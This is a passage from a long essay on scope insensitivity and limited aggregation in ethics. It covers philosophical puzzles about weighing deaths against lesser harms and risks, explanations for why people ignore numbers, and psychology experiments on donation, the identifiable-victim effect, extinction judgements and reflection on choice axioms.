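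If the rescuer measures each claim against the strongest claim on the opposite side, the one newcomer to the smaller group counts, because the competing claims are severe impairments, but the billion newcomers to the larger group don't, because the competing claim is a death. Since the original decision was close, the one newcomer can tip it. The rescuer should then abandon the larger group, even though a billion more people have joined it and only one has joined the smaller.

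The rescuer could instead measure every claim against the strongest claim on either side. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew on their way to save 100 people from mild impairment instead of ten who face severe impairment. They learn that a dying person is with the 100 and row harder, but their ethics adviser radios them to turn back. Under this rule, the death makes the 100 claims irrelevant, and one death doesn't outweigh ten severe impairments. Turning back can't be defended as respect for the dying person, because the crew would have saved that person along with the 100.

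Defenders of limited aggregation have changed the rule in response. In the version that Van Gils and Tomlin developed from Tadros's work, as Kneer and Viehoff describe it, the rescuer cancels claims against one another in stages, starting with the strongest. This seems to give the right result in both cases. In the first case, the ten severe impairments cancel the death with a little left over, and the billion mild impairments are then weighed against only one. In the lifeboat case, the death cancels most of the ten severe impairments, and the 100 mild impairments outweigh the rest.

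The change creates a problem in a case from Frances Kamm. A doctor can save only one of two dying people, and saving the second would leave enough medicine to cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks a sore throat is too trivial to decide who lives. Under the staged rule, the two deaths cancel, so the sore throat decides who is saved. The rule also requires two sides to compare, so it isn't clear how a health service with twenty possible programmes would apply it.

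### Small risks of death

Norcross considers a national speed limit of 50 miles an hour, which most people think the United States has no duty to impose. He looks for a moral difference between leaving the limit higher and killing an innocent person to prevent a vast number of headaches. Drivers' acceptance of the risk can't be the whole difference, because many victims are children, pedestrians or people who breathe the exhaust fumes. It also doesn't seem to matter that nobody can tell which victims would have lived under a lower limit, since a law to execute two voters chosen at random would be no better than a law to execute two named people. Killing may be worse than letting people die, but he argues that this could explain the difference only if one killing were worse than letting any number of people die.

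*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) later condensed the argument into two steps. The first is that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five of them on average. The second is that five million such risks are better than five million day-long headaches, since a sensible person would take the risk to avoid the headache. So one death is better than five million headaches.

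The standard for judging risk in the first step is how many people will die, and in the second it is what each person would choose for themselves. A defender of limited aggregation can resist the argument by using only one of these standards, but then has to say which.

*A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk 2024) describes a case like those Joe Horton has used to press this problem. After a shipwreck, one passenger is on a desert island and will die of thirst. All the others are on a second island and will get migraines. A captain can bring water to only one island, which would either reduce the death to a migraine or prevent the other migraines. Because of thick fog, neither the captain nor the passengers know who is where. Whoever is on the desert island, the choice is between preventing one person's death and preventing other people's migraines, so the captain should go there.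 But then every passenger will certainly get a migraine. If the captain went to the second island instead, each passenger would have a tiny chance of dying and would otherwise be fine. With enough passengers, all of them would probably prefer that.

Few people live as if no risk of death, however small, is worth running to avoid a migraine. A defender could still answer that none is, but Kowalczyk's own puzzle works even for people who live that way. Without medicine, one person on island A will die, 1,000 people on B will each lose an arm, and a million on C will each lose a finger. The captain is between two of the islands and can't see which. Three cases are equally likely: A is near and B far, B is near and C far, or C is near and A far. If limited aggregation favours B over A, C over B and A over C, it favours the farther island every time. Yet every islander has a one-in-three chance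 of rescue whichever way the captain goes, and would suffer less while waiting if the captain chose the nearer island, so all 1,001,001 of them would vote for the nearer one.

Someone who adds up every harm avoids this puzzle, because it depends on the cycle. Defenders of limited aggregation have to choose between two ways of handling risk. In the ex ante version, they discount each person's harm by its probability before deciding which claims are relevant, which implies that the captain should go to the nearer island. In the ex post version, they decide which harms would be relevant in each possible outcome before weighting the totals by probability, which implies that the captain should go to the farther island, against everyone's wishes.

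The choice between the ex post and ex ante versions matters for public health. Suppose a health service can either treat one patient who will otherwise die or vaccinate ten million people, each of whom has a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in an epidemic. Without the vaccine, about a thousand of them will die. On the ex post version, the service should vaccinate, because a thousand deaths outweigh one. On the ex ante version, each person's claim to the vaccine is only a ten-thousandth as strong as the patient's claim to treatment. If that is too weak to be relevant, the service should treat the patient, even if the vaccine would save a million people out of ten billion.

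According to Tomlin, Michael Otsuka refuses to add up the complaints of people at low risk and weigh the total against one person's certain and serious harm. This view is hard to accept in the vaccine case, because the thousand people who would die are as real as the patient, even though nobody knows yet who they are.

But on the ex post version, the government would have to keep lowering speed limits, because faster journeys can't outweigh a death and somebody in a large country is almost certain to die in a crash. The same reasoning would ban a painkiller that killed one user in a million, though most people with a bad headache would gladly take it. The ex ante version permits both faster driving and the painkiller, because it compares each person's small risk of death with small benefits.

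Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people end up suffering and the risks they live with. Kowalczyk warns that mixed views may inherit problems from both sides and lack a unifying rationale.

The two versions agree when people face similar risks. If 50,000 people in one city and 5,000 in another each have a 1% chance of dying, protecting the first city is ten times as important under both versions. They differ when one option helps a few people in grave danger and the other helps many people in slight danger, as often happens when a health service chooses between treatment and prevention.

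## What legitimate concerns might a response that ignores numbers reflect?

People who respond the same way to 2,000 birds and to 200,000 may be answering a question other than how much better it is to save the larger number. They might be working out what they personally owe, whom they may put first, what it is decent to feel, or what they would refuse to do under pressure. Each of these questions makes a flat response reasonable in some cases but implies that numbers should matter in others, so we can check whether people are really answering it by seeing whether their responses change in those other cases.

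### What one person owes

A donor may interpret a request for help as a question about their own contribution. "I give 5% of my income" is a sensible answer, and it stays the same no matter how many people need help.

Fairness alone doesn't lead to a flat response, because a fair share grows in proportion to the problem. Suppose 1,000 neighbours split the cost of a rescue equally, at $50 per person rescued. Each neighbour owes $5 if 100 people need rescuing and $500 if 10,000 do. The response is flat only if we also cap what anyone can be morally required to give, and then only for problems large enough to reach the cap.

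The cap also limits how much a person must give, but it doesn't determine where the money should go. Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021) point out that a donor can double their impact by doubling their gift, but can multiply it by ten, 100 or 1,000 by choosing a more effective charity. Someone who owes only $80 still has good reason to ask how many birds it will save. This is partly why effective altruism doesn't depend on a demanding theory of duty. Wiblin and Harris (2022), in *Andreas Mogensen on whether effective altruism is just for consequentialists*, suggest that a simple principle of beneficence is probably the only premise it needs.

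### Family, friends and a life of one's own

A mother who pays for her son's operation, when the same money could save two strangers abroad, is probably asking whether she may put her son first, rather than comparing one life with two. Most people think she may, and would say the same if the money could save three strangers or ten.

This permission explains a flat response only over a certain range. Suppose the mother may count her son's life as heavily as those of a hundred strangers. Then she may choose him over two strangers or over ninety, but not over a thousand. Numbers would be irrelevant at every scale only if the permission were absolute, and hardly anyone believes in absolute permissions. Even if a violinist may devote her life to music instead of famine relief, she must interrupt a recital to warn a city about a flood.

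The permission also does not apply to a choice between two groups of strangers, where the person choosing has no child or recital to protect.

### Feelings that fit

Suppose a man reads that an earthquake has killed 1,000 people, and a year later that another has killed 50,000. He is about equally horrified both times. If his horror reflects a judgment that the event deserves horror, he is right in both cases. Grief can be appropriate without being proportional to the number of deaths, and nobody could bear 50,000 times the grief that one death deserves.

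This seems a good defence of the feeling, but it gives no reason to let the feeling decide where help goes. As Soares argued, people can act on the size of a problem without a feeling to match. Singer quotes Rachel Maley, a Chicago pianist, who wrote, "Numbers turned me into an altruist." She had discovered that the price of her gym membership could pay for curing blindness.

One case suggests that we should sometimes let feeling decide. Singer argues that if we must make a sacrifice to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, we must also donate to save distant lives. But very similar reasoning seems to imply that we should let the child drown if we could save more lives by donating. Mogensen (2019) discusses this implication, which most people find horrendous, in *The callousness objection*. He tries to preserve both the intuition that our duty to donate is as strong as our duty to save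 the child and the intuition that we still shouldn't leave the child to drown to save more people through donations.

The two intuitions can both be right if a duty's strength is the amount a person must sacrifice to fulfil it. We might have to give up $5,000 in either case, but the rescue takes priority whenever we can't do both.

Whatever best explains it, the horror of walking away from a drowning child concerns a particular child who needs this passer-by now. It doesn't carry over to two distant appeals with no child in sight. It also doesn't help someone choose between a pond with one child in it and a pond with five, because walking away from either is horrible and the number of children is the obvious thing left to consider.

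### Refusals that are hard to exploit

A government that never pays ransoms gives the same answer for three hostages as for 300. It is deciding both what to do about these hostages and what future kidnappers should expect. If it paid whenever more than 100 lives were at stake, kidnappers would have a reason to seize 101 people. An unconditional refusal may lead to deaths today, but it removes that incentive.

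Ignoring numbers also protects people from made-up numbers. Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, observes that Pascal used expected value to argue for believing in God, and that atheists have since used it to argue against. Both sides "can always pick particular probabilities and utilities" that suit what they already believed. Someone with a firm rule against torture is harder to persuade with an invented figure.

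But this defence works only against an opponent who adapts. Malaria doesn't infect more children when donors respond to the number of infections, and nobody was threatening the birds in the oil ponds to extract money. Charities are an intermediate case, since donors who pay in proportion to the claimed number of victims reward exaggeration. Donors can deal with that by checking the claims, which is better than ignoring them. Refusing ransoms is also consistent with calculation, because a government that compared the long-run effects of paying and refusing might well choose to refuse every time.

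### Intuition as a learned skill

In all of these cases, people could explain their reasons if asked. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2014) defends intuitions that people can't explain. He argues that our emotional responses come from a flexible learning system, not a set of crude reflexes. His example is a defence lawyer who has presented overwhelming evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She abandons her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. Years of experience shaped her hunch, though she could hardly have said how.

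Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, adds evidence from animals. When a rat rests after exploring a maze, its brain replays routes and begins to construct short cuts the rat has never taken. If experience can teach a rat that much, it may also teach people more about right and wrong than they can put into words. For example, a health minister might feel little more enthusiasm for a plan that promises to save a million people than for one that promises to save ten thousand, perhaps because she has learned from many earlier plans that the grandest promises are the least reliable. Her lack of extra enthusiasm would then be a reasonable judgement about how such plans turn out.

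Gigerenzer, a psychologist, argues that simple rules which ignore information can beat calculation. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of choosing the best mix of investments, but he divided his own retirement savings equally among the available options. Studies have found that this rule, called 1/N, outperforms his method even when the method uses ten years of stock data. With 50 options, the method needs about 500 years of data to do better.

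The reason is that the method has to estimate many quantities. For 50 investments it needs 50 average returns, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances, which measure how each pair moves together. Small errors in these estimates can lead to a badly chosen mix. The 1/N rule is crude, but it estimates nothing, so it avoids these errors. Gigerenzer distinguishes "small worlds", where people know every option, outcome and probability, from "large worlds", where they don't. Calculation gives the best answer in a small world but may do worse than a simple rule in a large one.

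A donor who splits $100 equally among every charity that writes to her is using 1/N and ignoring the numbers completely. Whether she is being as sensible as Markowitz depends on how much the charities differ compared with the errors in estimating their effects. Suppose one charity helps 100 times as many people per dollar as another, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The better charity will still appear at least eleven times as good, and a donor who splits her money equally between the two gives up almost half the good she could do. The shoppers who valued birds had even less reason to ignore the numbers, because the survey stated how many birds they would save.

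### Familiar rules in unfamiliar places

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that simple moral rules usually work well, but he thinks people go wrong when they apply them outside the conditions that made them sensible. *Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy* (Rachlinski, 2008) discusses one of his examples, a rule against knowingly causing a death. The rule is excellent in ordinary life, but it can make someone who openly counts the deaths a policy will cause seem callous, even if they are trying to minimise those deaths.

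Another of Sunstein's examples comes from a 2003 study by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff. Participants chose between two cars with different airbags. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the crash, while drivers of the second had a 1% chance of dying from the crash and a further 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag. More than two-thirds chose the first car, which was about twice as dangerous. When the choice was simply between a 2% risk and a 1.01% risk, people preferred the smaller one. Sunstein thinks people have learned to punish betrayals of trust. That response makes sense toward a babysitter but not toward an airbag, because an airbag can't betray anyone.

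Rachlinski describes criticisms that the research tradition behind Sunstein's argument makes people look inept and assumes that everyone thinks the same way, although some people solve the standard puzzles correctly. He thinks Sunstein avoids these problems by proposing narrow rules for particular situations, but adds that Sunstein sometimes seems to be inventing new rules. This is a weakness, since anyone can invent a rule to explain away a judgement they dislike. Sunstein recognises that opponents of utilitarianism could call utilitarianism itself a misfiring rule of thumb.

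Gigerenzer objects to treating every departure from a utilitarian calculation as a pitfall, because doing so assumes that full optimisation is the right standard, when people can rarely optimise in a large world. His objection has some force when the probabilities are guesses. It is a weak defence of people who chose the more dangerous car, because the experimenters had told them all the probabilities.

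### Feedback from similar cases

Railton, Gigerenzer and Sunstein all think the value of an intuition depends on where people learned it and where they use it. Greene (2017) argues in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* that learning a good intuition requires a representative set of cases and feedback that matches what we actually value. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. A rat whose favourite food contains a slow, undetectable poison will go on enjoying its meals until it dies. Railton accepts that poor or unrepresentative experience produces poor intuitions, so he and Greene differ mainly in how often they think this happens.

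Rare catastrophes meet neither requirement. Officials have no repeated experience of nuclear war from which to learn which decisions work. Years without a catastrophe can even make inadequate precautions seem effective. Our inherited instincts are no more reliable here, since our distant ancestors never made choices that affected millions of people.

People who calculate lack feedback too, since nobody can easily check an estimate that a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. But people who reason explicitly can learn about a danger without experiencing it. Greene illustrates this by imagining that rats understand English. A rat that acts on a mental model of consequences could learn about a poison by being told, whereas one that acts purely on habit would have to feel ill first. Similarly, someone planning for a pandemic can use laboratory evidence about how a virus spreads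 without having lived through an outbreak.

Decisions about unprecedented events also have familiar parts. People have seen many leaders claim that an emergency justified secrecy or broken promises, and have often seen the results. Unease about a plan that relies on either may therefore deserve attention even if the emergency is new. A weak response to the difference between one million deaths and a hundred million isn't based on comparable experience.

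### What other people reward

Bethany Burum, Martin Nowak and Moshe Hoffman proposed in 2020 that people praise donors for generous acts that are easy to see and recognise, but take little notice of how much good those acts do. On their account, donors have therefore come, through genes or culture, to care about giving but not about giving effectively. In their experiments, people were more sensitive to effectiveness when helping themselves or their families, and observers' rewards didn't depend on how effective a donation was, or even on how large it was.

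*Psychological barriers to effective altruism* offers a related evolutionary account based on the motives of favouring one's own group, seeking status and conforming. *Cues Attention and Charitable Giving* refers to a large literature in which donors do respond to the expected consequences of their gifts, so we should not conclude from either account that donors ignore results altogether.

If Burum and her colleagues are right, their account explains why people ignore effectiveness but gives no one a reason to ignore it. If a donor gets no extra praise for saving more children, that does not show that the additional children matter less. Gigerenzer (2008) draws the same distinction in *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?*, writing that heuristics explain what people do but "are not normative ideals".

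His work on organ donation shows how easily we can misread behaviour as a moral view. When asked, 69% of Danes and 81% of Swedes said they were willing to donate an organ after death. Yet only about 4% of Danes were potential donors, compared with 86% of Swedes. Danes had to opt in, while Swedes were donors unless they opted out, and most people in both countries did nothing. The low Danish figure was a result of the default rather than a moral principle.

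An evolutionary explanation doesn't refute a principle either. There may be a good argument for capping what each person owes, even if most people who give a fixed amount have never considered it.

### Limited computing power

Perhaps people ignore numbers because thinking about everyone affected would take too much effort. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, present a mathematical version of this idea. A person with limited time and attention must choose how many individuals, groups and relationships to consider separately (the breadth, b) and how many steps ahead to trace the consequences (the depth, H). They propose a simple cost formula with a fixed budget B:

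αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

Here α and β are positive constants, and p is at least 1. If p is 1 and the first term is small, considering twice as many individuals and relationships means looking only half as far ahead.

In one example, a moderator of an online community can punish only two extremists or also punish a third user who connects them to moderate users. Punishing all three seems better if the moderator looks two steps ahead, but worse if the moderator looks ten steps ahead, because resentment builds up. Tracing the consequences for a few people can therefore be a better use of limited thought than listing everyone affected.

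This could justify treating 200,000 birds as a single group rather than considering each one, but it doesn't justify ignoring how many there are. In the model, all members of a group must receive the same treatment, but every member still counts towards the total value. Keeping track of the count also takes little effort, since 200,000 has only two more digits than 2,000. Kanwal and colleagues themselves write that limited resources do not excuse moral failings.

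### When people should start to count

If one of these concerns explains why people ignore numbers, people should start to count when the concern no longer applies.

| Concern | Numbers should start to matter when |
|---|---|
| A limit on what one person owes | The person is deciding where a fixed sum goes, or is spending public money |
| Permission to favour one's own | Only strangers are affected, and the person gives up nothing |
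| A fitting emotion | The person has to choose between two tragedies |
| Resistance to manipulation | Nobody can gain from threats or exaggeration |
| Learned competence | The person has made many similar choices and seen the results |

Students in Kogut and Ritov's study gave more to seven children than to one when they had to choose between them. We would expect this if they had a limited sum to give, or if donations made without that choice mostly expressed a feeling. People also pay more attention to effectiveness when helping their families. This fits the idea of learned competence, because they have more practice at helping family and can see the results, but it fits the account based on praise equally well.

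Legitimate concerns are harder to identify when people make choices on behalf of the public. *Quantitative biases (the ‘distorted altruist’)* summarises 1997 research by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues in which some participants imagined being an official in a small developing country. They judged that saving a fixed number of lives did more good when fewer people were at risk. The scenarios were hypothetical, but the participants were not giving up their own money, protecting relatives or facing a blackmailer. A limit on moral duties or a permission to favour one's family therefore cannot explain why they valued the same number of lives differently.

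The drinking-water survey in Herrin is even harder to explain, because the households were buying safety for themselves. They had no duty to contribute and no tragedy to mourn, yet their offers rose far less than the reduction in risk did. Learned competence is the only concern in the table that helps to explain this, because the households lacked it. Nobody gets much practice at preventing a cancer that would appear decades later.

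## When people see their inconsistency, which judgement do they keep?

Suppose a woman would pay $3 to save one oiled bird and $80 to save 2,000. If every bird is worth the same, her answers conflict, because $3 for one bird implies $6,000 for 2,000, and $80 for 2,000 implies 4 cents for one. She could keep the $3 and multiply, as Soares's student Daniel did, or keep the $80 and divide. She has to change something to be consistent, but consistency alone doesn't determine what.

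She could also drop the assumption that every bird is worth the same. Both of her answers fit a curve on which value rises by about 0.43% for each 1% increase in the number of birds. So showing that she made a mistake still requires background independence, the premise that the value of saving one more bird doesn't depend on how many others are safe.

### Shut up and divide

The argument for dividing comes from *Shut Up and Divide?* (Dai, 2010), a short LessWrong post by the computer engineer Wei Dai. Other readers of the site were absorbed by the case of Amanda Knox, an American student convicted of murder in Italy and later cleared by a higher court. Dai felt no interest and tried to work out why. He and Yudkowsky had both noticed that concern doesn't grow with the number of people affected. Yudkowsky had multiplied his concern for individuals into an enormous concern for humanity, while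 Dai started from a limited concern for humanity and divided it among everyone, which made it seem crazy to care much about one stranger in the news.

Dai challenges readers to explain why multiplying is better than dividing, since "the apparent symmetry between them seems hard to break", but doesn't recommend dividing. One reader of Soares's *On caring*, who cared little about six billion strangers taken together, did divide, and concluded that a typical stranger could matter no more than a six-billionth as much. Dai also mentions that we could keep our scope insensitivity, as we keep our boredom. When we enjoy a song less at the hundredth hearing, we don't think we have made an arithmetical error.

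The best answer to Dai is that a feeling about one bird is a better measurement than a feeling about thousands. Kitchen scales that go up to 5 kilos will show 5 for both a 20-kilo and a 40-kilo sack of potatoes. To weigh a sack, a cook should weigh one potato and multiply by the number of potatoes. Dividing 5 kilos by the number of potatoes gives a different weight per potato for each size of sack. Similarly, dividing the mall shoppers' offers by the number of birds gives a different value per bird for each number of birds.

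One weakness of this analogy is that a potato has a weight whatever the scales show, while a stranger may matter to someone only as much as that person cares. If so, a response that barely grows when millions are at stake is as much a fact about that person's values as a strong response to one stranger. The analogy should still persuade people who think a stranger's life has value whether or not anyone cares about it, which probably includes most people who are tempted to multiply by the number of lives.

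Another reply appeals to how much people wish they cared. Someone who feels little about a distant famine may well wish they felt more, but hardly anyone who has jumped into a pond to save a child wishes they had cared less. This favours raising concern for the famine over lowering concern for the child, though perhaps not in full proportion to the number of people affected. Fully proportional concern would make a person care far more about humanity than about their own family, which few people want.

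People also tend to care more about strangers as they get to know them, and what they discover, such as a sense of humour or a fear of dying, was there before they met. This suggests indifference to strangers is partly ignorance. But a father usually cares more about a newborn son he has never held than about a colleague he has known for years. Much of his caring therefore comes from the relationship, not from what he knows about the person.

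For many decisions, it doesn't matter whether we multiply or divide, because both give the same ratios. Yudkowsky's donor, who could save either 25,000 or 50,000 people with the same $100, should save the 50,000 however much each life is worth. The choice of method can affect whether the donor should give the $100 at all. Dividing is therefore a serious challenge to demanding views about how much to give, but it doesn't justify ignoring numbers when spending a fixed budget.

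### What happens when people learn about the bias

If people learn that they respond more strongly to one victim than to many, do they raise the weaker response or lower the stronger one? In *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tested this with 121 people at a Pennsylvania university. Each earned $5 for filling in an unrelated survey and then received a letter inviting them to give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Some letters showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger. Others gave figures about millions of people short of food in Africa.

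Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people typically react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Its example was Baby Jessica, a child who fell down a well in Texas and drew more than $700,000 in donations.

| Average gift | No lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Letter about Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Letter with statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson halved the gifts to Rokia and made no significant difference to the others. In another experiment, with 159 people, printing the statistics beside Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. In a third, 165 people did a warm-up exercise before reading the letter. Those who had described their feelings gave Rokia $2.34 on average, significantly more than those who had solved arithmetic problems. Neither exercise changed what people gave in response to statistics.

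People kept the weaker response and lowered the stronger one to match, which resembles dividing. The result doesn't test multiplying, because a dollar buys the same amount of food whether a letter mentions one child or millions of people. A consistent donor would therefore give the same amount in response to either letter. Small and colleagues say that there is no correct amount to give and that the bias is that "people care inconsistently", so raising the smaller gifts would have corrected it equally well.

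Reflection may not always make people less generous. In a 2002 study, participants decided which AIDS patients deserved subsidised drugs. Liberals who had to do a distracting task at the same time gave less help to patients they blamed for their illness, but liberals who could think undisturbed helped all patients equally.

The main result may not be reliable either. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the experiments that used the lesson and the added statistics, with about 1,000 people and hypothetical donations. People said they would give no more to Rokia than to victims described by statistics, so there was no gap for the lesson to close. Maier and colleagues suggest that people were insensitive to the number of victims. The original experiments had the important advantage of using real money, but the first had only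 about 30 people in each group. The claim that thinking about the bias makes people callous needs to be tested in a large study with real donations before we can rely on it heavily.

### Options side by side

Showing people both options at once can also expose an inconsistency. In a 1998 experiment by Christopher Hsee, people who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware offered about $33 for it. People who saw only a larger set, with the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and nine broken ones, offered about $23. People who saw both sets offered slightly more for the larger one.

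Max Bazerman and colleagues had found a similar reversal in 1992. When people judged one outcome at a time, they were happier with $500 each for themselves and a neighbour than with $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour. When they compared the two, most preferred the unequal split.

With the dinnerware, the side-by-side judgement is clearly better, because the larger set contains everything in the smaller one. The second case is less clear, because comparing the options makes it obvious that $600 is more than $500 but may also distract people from an unfairness that will bother them after they choose.

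It also matters whether people evaluate the two options or choose between them. In *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, Erlandsson (2021) had 9,187 people evaluate one medical aid project alone, evaluate two together, or choose between two.

Kogut and Ritov's results seem to depend on whether people have to choose. Students who had to choose between one child and seven gave more to the seven. But Small and colleagues report that when people could give to either or both, they gave similar amounts to the single child and the group, and less on average than people who saw only one appeal. Comparison removed the single child's advantage in both formats.

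### Behind a veil of ignorance

John Rawls's veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing their own position in it. In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman applied it to particular dilemmas in seven experiments with 6,261 people. Participants first said what they would want if they were equally likely to be any of the people affected, and then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma.

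In one hypothetical case, pushing a man off a footbridge would kill him but stop a trolley from killing five others. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six would have a five-in-six chance of surviving if somebody pushed the man, and a one-in-six chance otherwise. People who had thought about the case this way were more likely to approve of pushing him. In another experiment, the same exercise made people more likely to give real money to the more effective of two charities.

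This is some evidence that people move towards saving the larger number when they think impartially. But the exercise also changes the question from a conflict between six people to a gamble for one. A person could accept that gamble and still believe that nobody may impose it on the man on the bridge. The charity result avoids this problem because neither donation involves killing anyone.

People behind a veil of ignorance don't always choose the larger total either. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* reports five experiments in which 2,508 people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Participants who didn't know their own position in the group were more likely than those who did to choose a principle that put the worst-off first.

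### Eighty per cent dead, or everyone

Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because extinction would also prevent any future generations from existing.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a similar question to 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, using a lesser catastrophe that killed 80% of people. Participants thought humanity should prevent its extinction, but in the basic version of the question only 23% thought the step from 80% dead to everyone dead was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead.

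If only people alive today count, the majority had the arithmetic right, since the first 80% of deaths are four times as many as the last 20%. Their answers are not evidence of scope insensitivity about present lives. Parfit's answer differs because he also counts future people, and several changes to the question made people more likely to agree with him.

| Version of the question | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
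|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44% |
| A catastrophe that sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Survivors go on to a utopian future | 77% |

The reminder in Schubert and colleagues' study doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, so many had probably overlooked the future rather than considered it and found it unimportant. Yet half of those who received the reminder still didn't find extinction uniquely bad, so reflection doesn't obviously remove the disagreement. Some may believe that nobody loses anything by never being born. Others may doubt that the future will be good, which would explain why the promise of a utopia made such a difference.

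### More lives, or proportionally more

Most of these experiments can't distinguish the belief that more lives matter more from the belief that value rises in proportion to lives. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing intensive care for newborns, an overwhelming majority of respondents would send a lifeboat to save five people instead of one. Taurek's proposal to toss a coin in such cases evidently has little public support. But someone who valued a rescue by the square root of the number saved would also choose the five, as would someone who thought the fifth life added almost nothing.

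The same is true of Kogut and Ritov's students. They gave the seven children about 2.3 times as much as the one child, which shows that they thought the number mattered, but not that they thought helping seven children was seven times as important as helping one.

A test of proportionality would have to compare gaps, as the extinction study did. For example, a researcher could ask whether going from 1,000 people saved to 2,000 is as great an improvement as going from none to 1,000. Without such a test, the evidence supports a preference for saving more people, which even most critics of multiplication share, but it doesn't establish that people endorse background independence when they think about it.

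### Ten lives and any number of cysts

People are much less willing to add up harms when the harms differ in severity. In Kneer and Viehoff's first experiment, participants read about a hospital manager who could afford one new operating room. Every three months, the room could serve either ten patients with a serious condition or a larger number with a milder one. Participants either entered how many milder cases would justify treating those instead or ticked a statement that no number would be enough. The researchers recruited 127 Americans online and kept the 77 who passed attention and comprehension checks.

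| Ten patients with the worse condition | Any number with the milder one | Said "no number" |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal appendicitis | Ganglion cyst (mild pain about once a month) | 94% |
| Fatal appendicitis | Chronic knee damage | 82% |
| Fatal appendicitis | Meningioma (constant, often severe headaches) | 68% |
| Meningioma | Ganglion cyst | 82% |
| Meningioma | Chronic knee damage | 56% |
| Chronic knee damage | Ganglion cyst | 86% |

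Across the six comparisons, 58% of participants were willing to add up the milder harms in some cases but not in others, 39% never were, and only 3% always were. Kneer and Viehoff take the 58% as support for limited aggregation, the kind of view Voorhoeve's rule expresses. The 39% followed a stricter policy of always helping the worst-off first, and would treat ten people with constant headaches before any number of people with bad knees.

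The form of the question may explain some of these refusals. To enter a number, a person has to work out how many cysts are as bad as ten deaths, while ticking the other box takes no effort. The box is also an easy way to express the attitude that lives come first. If the question required a number, someone who ticked the box might find that they do think some number of cysts is as bad as ten deaths.

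A later experiment by Kneer and Viehoff partly answers this worry. They asked 138 people whether a hospital should save one patient with a head injury or a very large number of severed fingers. This time both answers were ready-made statements, so neither took more effort, and 66% still said that no number of fingers would be enough. Earlier surveys by other researchers found that anywhere from a third to over half of people refuse to add up moderate harms, so the share who refuse, and whether it is a majority, evidently depends on the question.

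People sometimes also disregard small benefits when counting them wouldn't lead to any more deaths. In another of Kneer and Viehoff's experiments, with 109 people, a traveller has one dose of antidote and can save either of two women with fatal snakebites. Saving one of them would also let the traveller cure her husband's half-hour headache. Most participants (55%) said that the traveller should toss a coin. When the husband would instead have a mild headache about once a week for the rest of his life unless cured, only 22% chose the coin toss, and 67% chose to save his wife.

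These judgements don't seem to be more common among people who dislike thinking. In the operating-room experiment, neither people who said they enjoyed demanding thought nor people who said they trusted their hunches were more or less likely to answer "no number". With 77 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest link. More importantly, people who enjoy thinking hard may not have thought hard about cysts and deaths.

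### Seeing a broken axiom

Economists have studied a closely related question about gambles. Expected utility theory rests on axioms, or rules for consistent choice, including transitivity and independence. Independence requires that a person who prefers prize A to prize B still prefer A when the same chance of a third prize is added to both options. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, found that he had broken his own rules. He changed his choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

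Other people don't always follow his example. In a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky, violations of independence persisted after participants read arguments about whether to obey it. Steven Humphrey and Nadine-Yasmine Kruse found the same in 2024.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people whether they wanted some of their choices made for them according to each of six axioms, then had them choose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. About 85% wanted the axioms. Only about 10% wanted "control" rules that reversed the axioms, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C, so people weren't simply agreeing to any rule they were offered.

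People who had chosen to follow an axiom broke it about as often as people who hadn't. When they saw the conflict, they changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, renounced the axiom in 13%, and left both in place in just over a third. So when people did resolve a conflict, they usually kept the general rule.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, looked at each axiom separately. In the original data, people treated violations of only two axioms as mistakes, transitivity and the rule that adding a third option shouldn't reverse a choice between two others. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the third-option rule, with smaller effects. There was no reliable sign that people regarded violations of independence as mistakes.

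Transitivity is one of the premises of the argument that leads from torture to dust specks, so people's attachment to it gives that argument some support. Independence is one of the axioms behind weighting outcomes by their probability, but the evidence that people support it on reflection is much weaker.

But this doesn't necessarily mean that people reject independence. Bayle and colleagues also found no clear tendency for people to correct their choice when they had picked a lottery that another lottery beat at every prize level. Hardly anyone would defend such a choice, and the researchers suggest that people fail to recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when shown them.

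### How much reflection can prove

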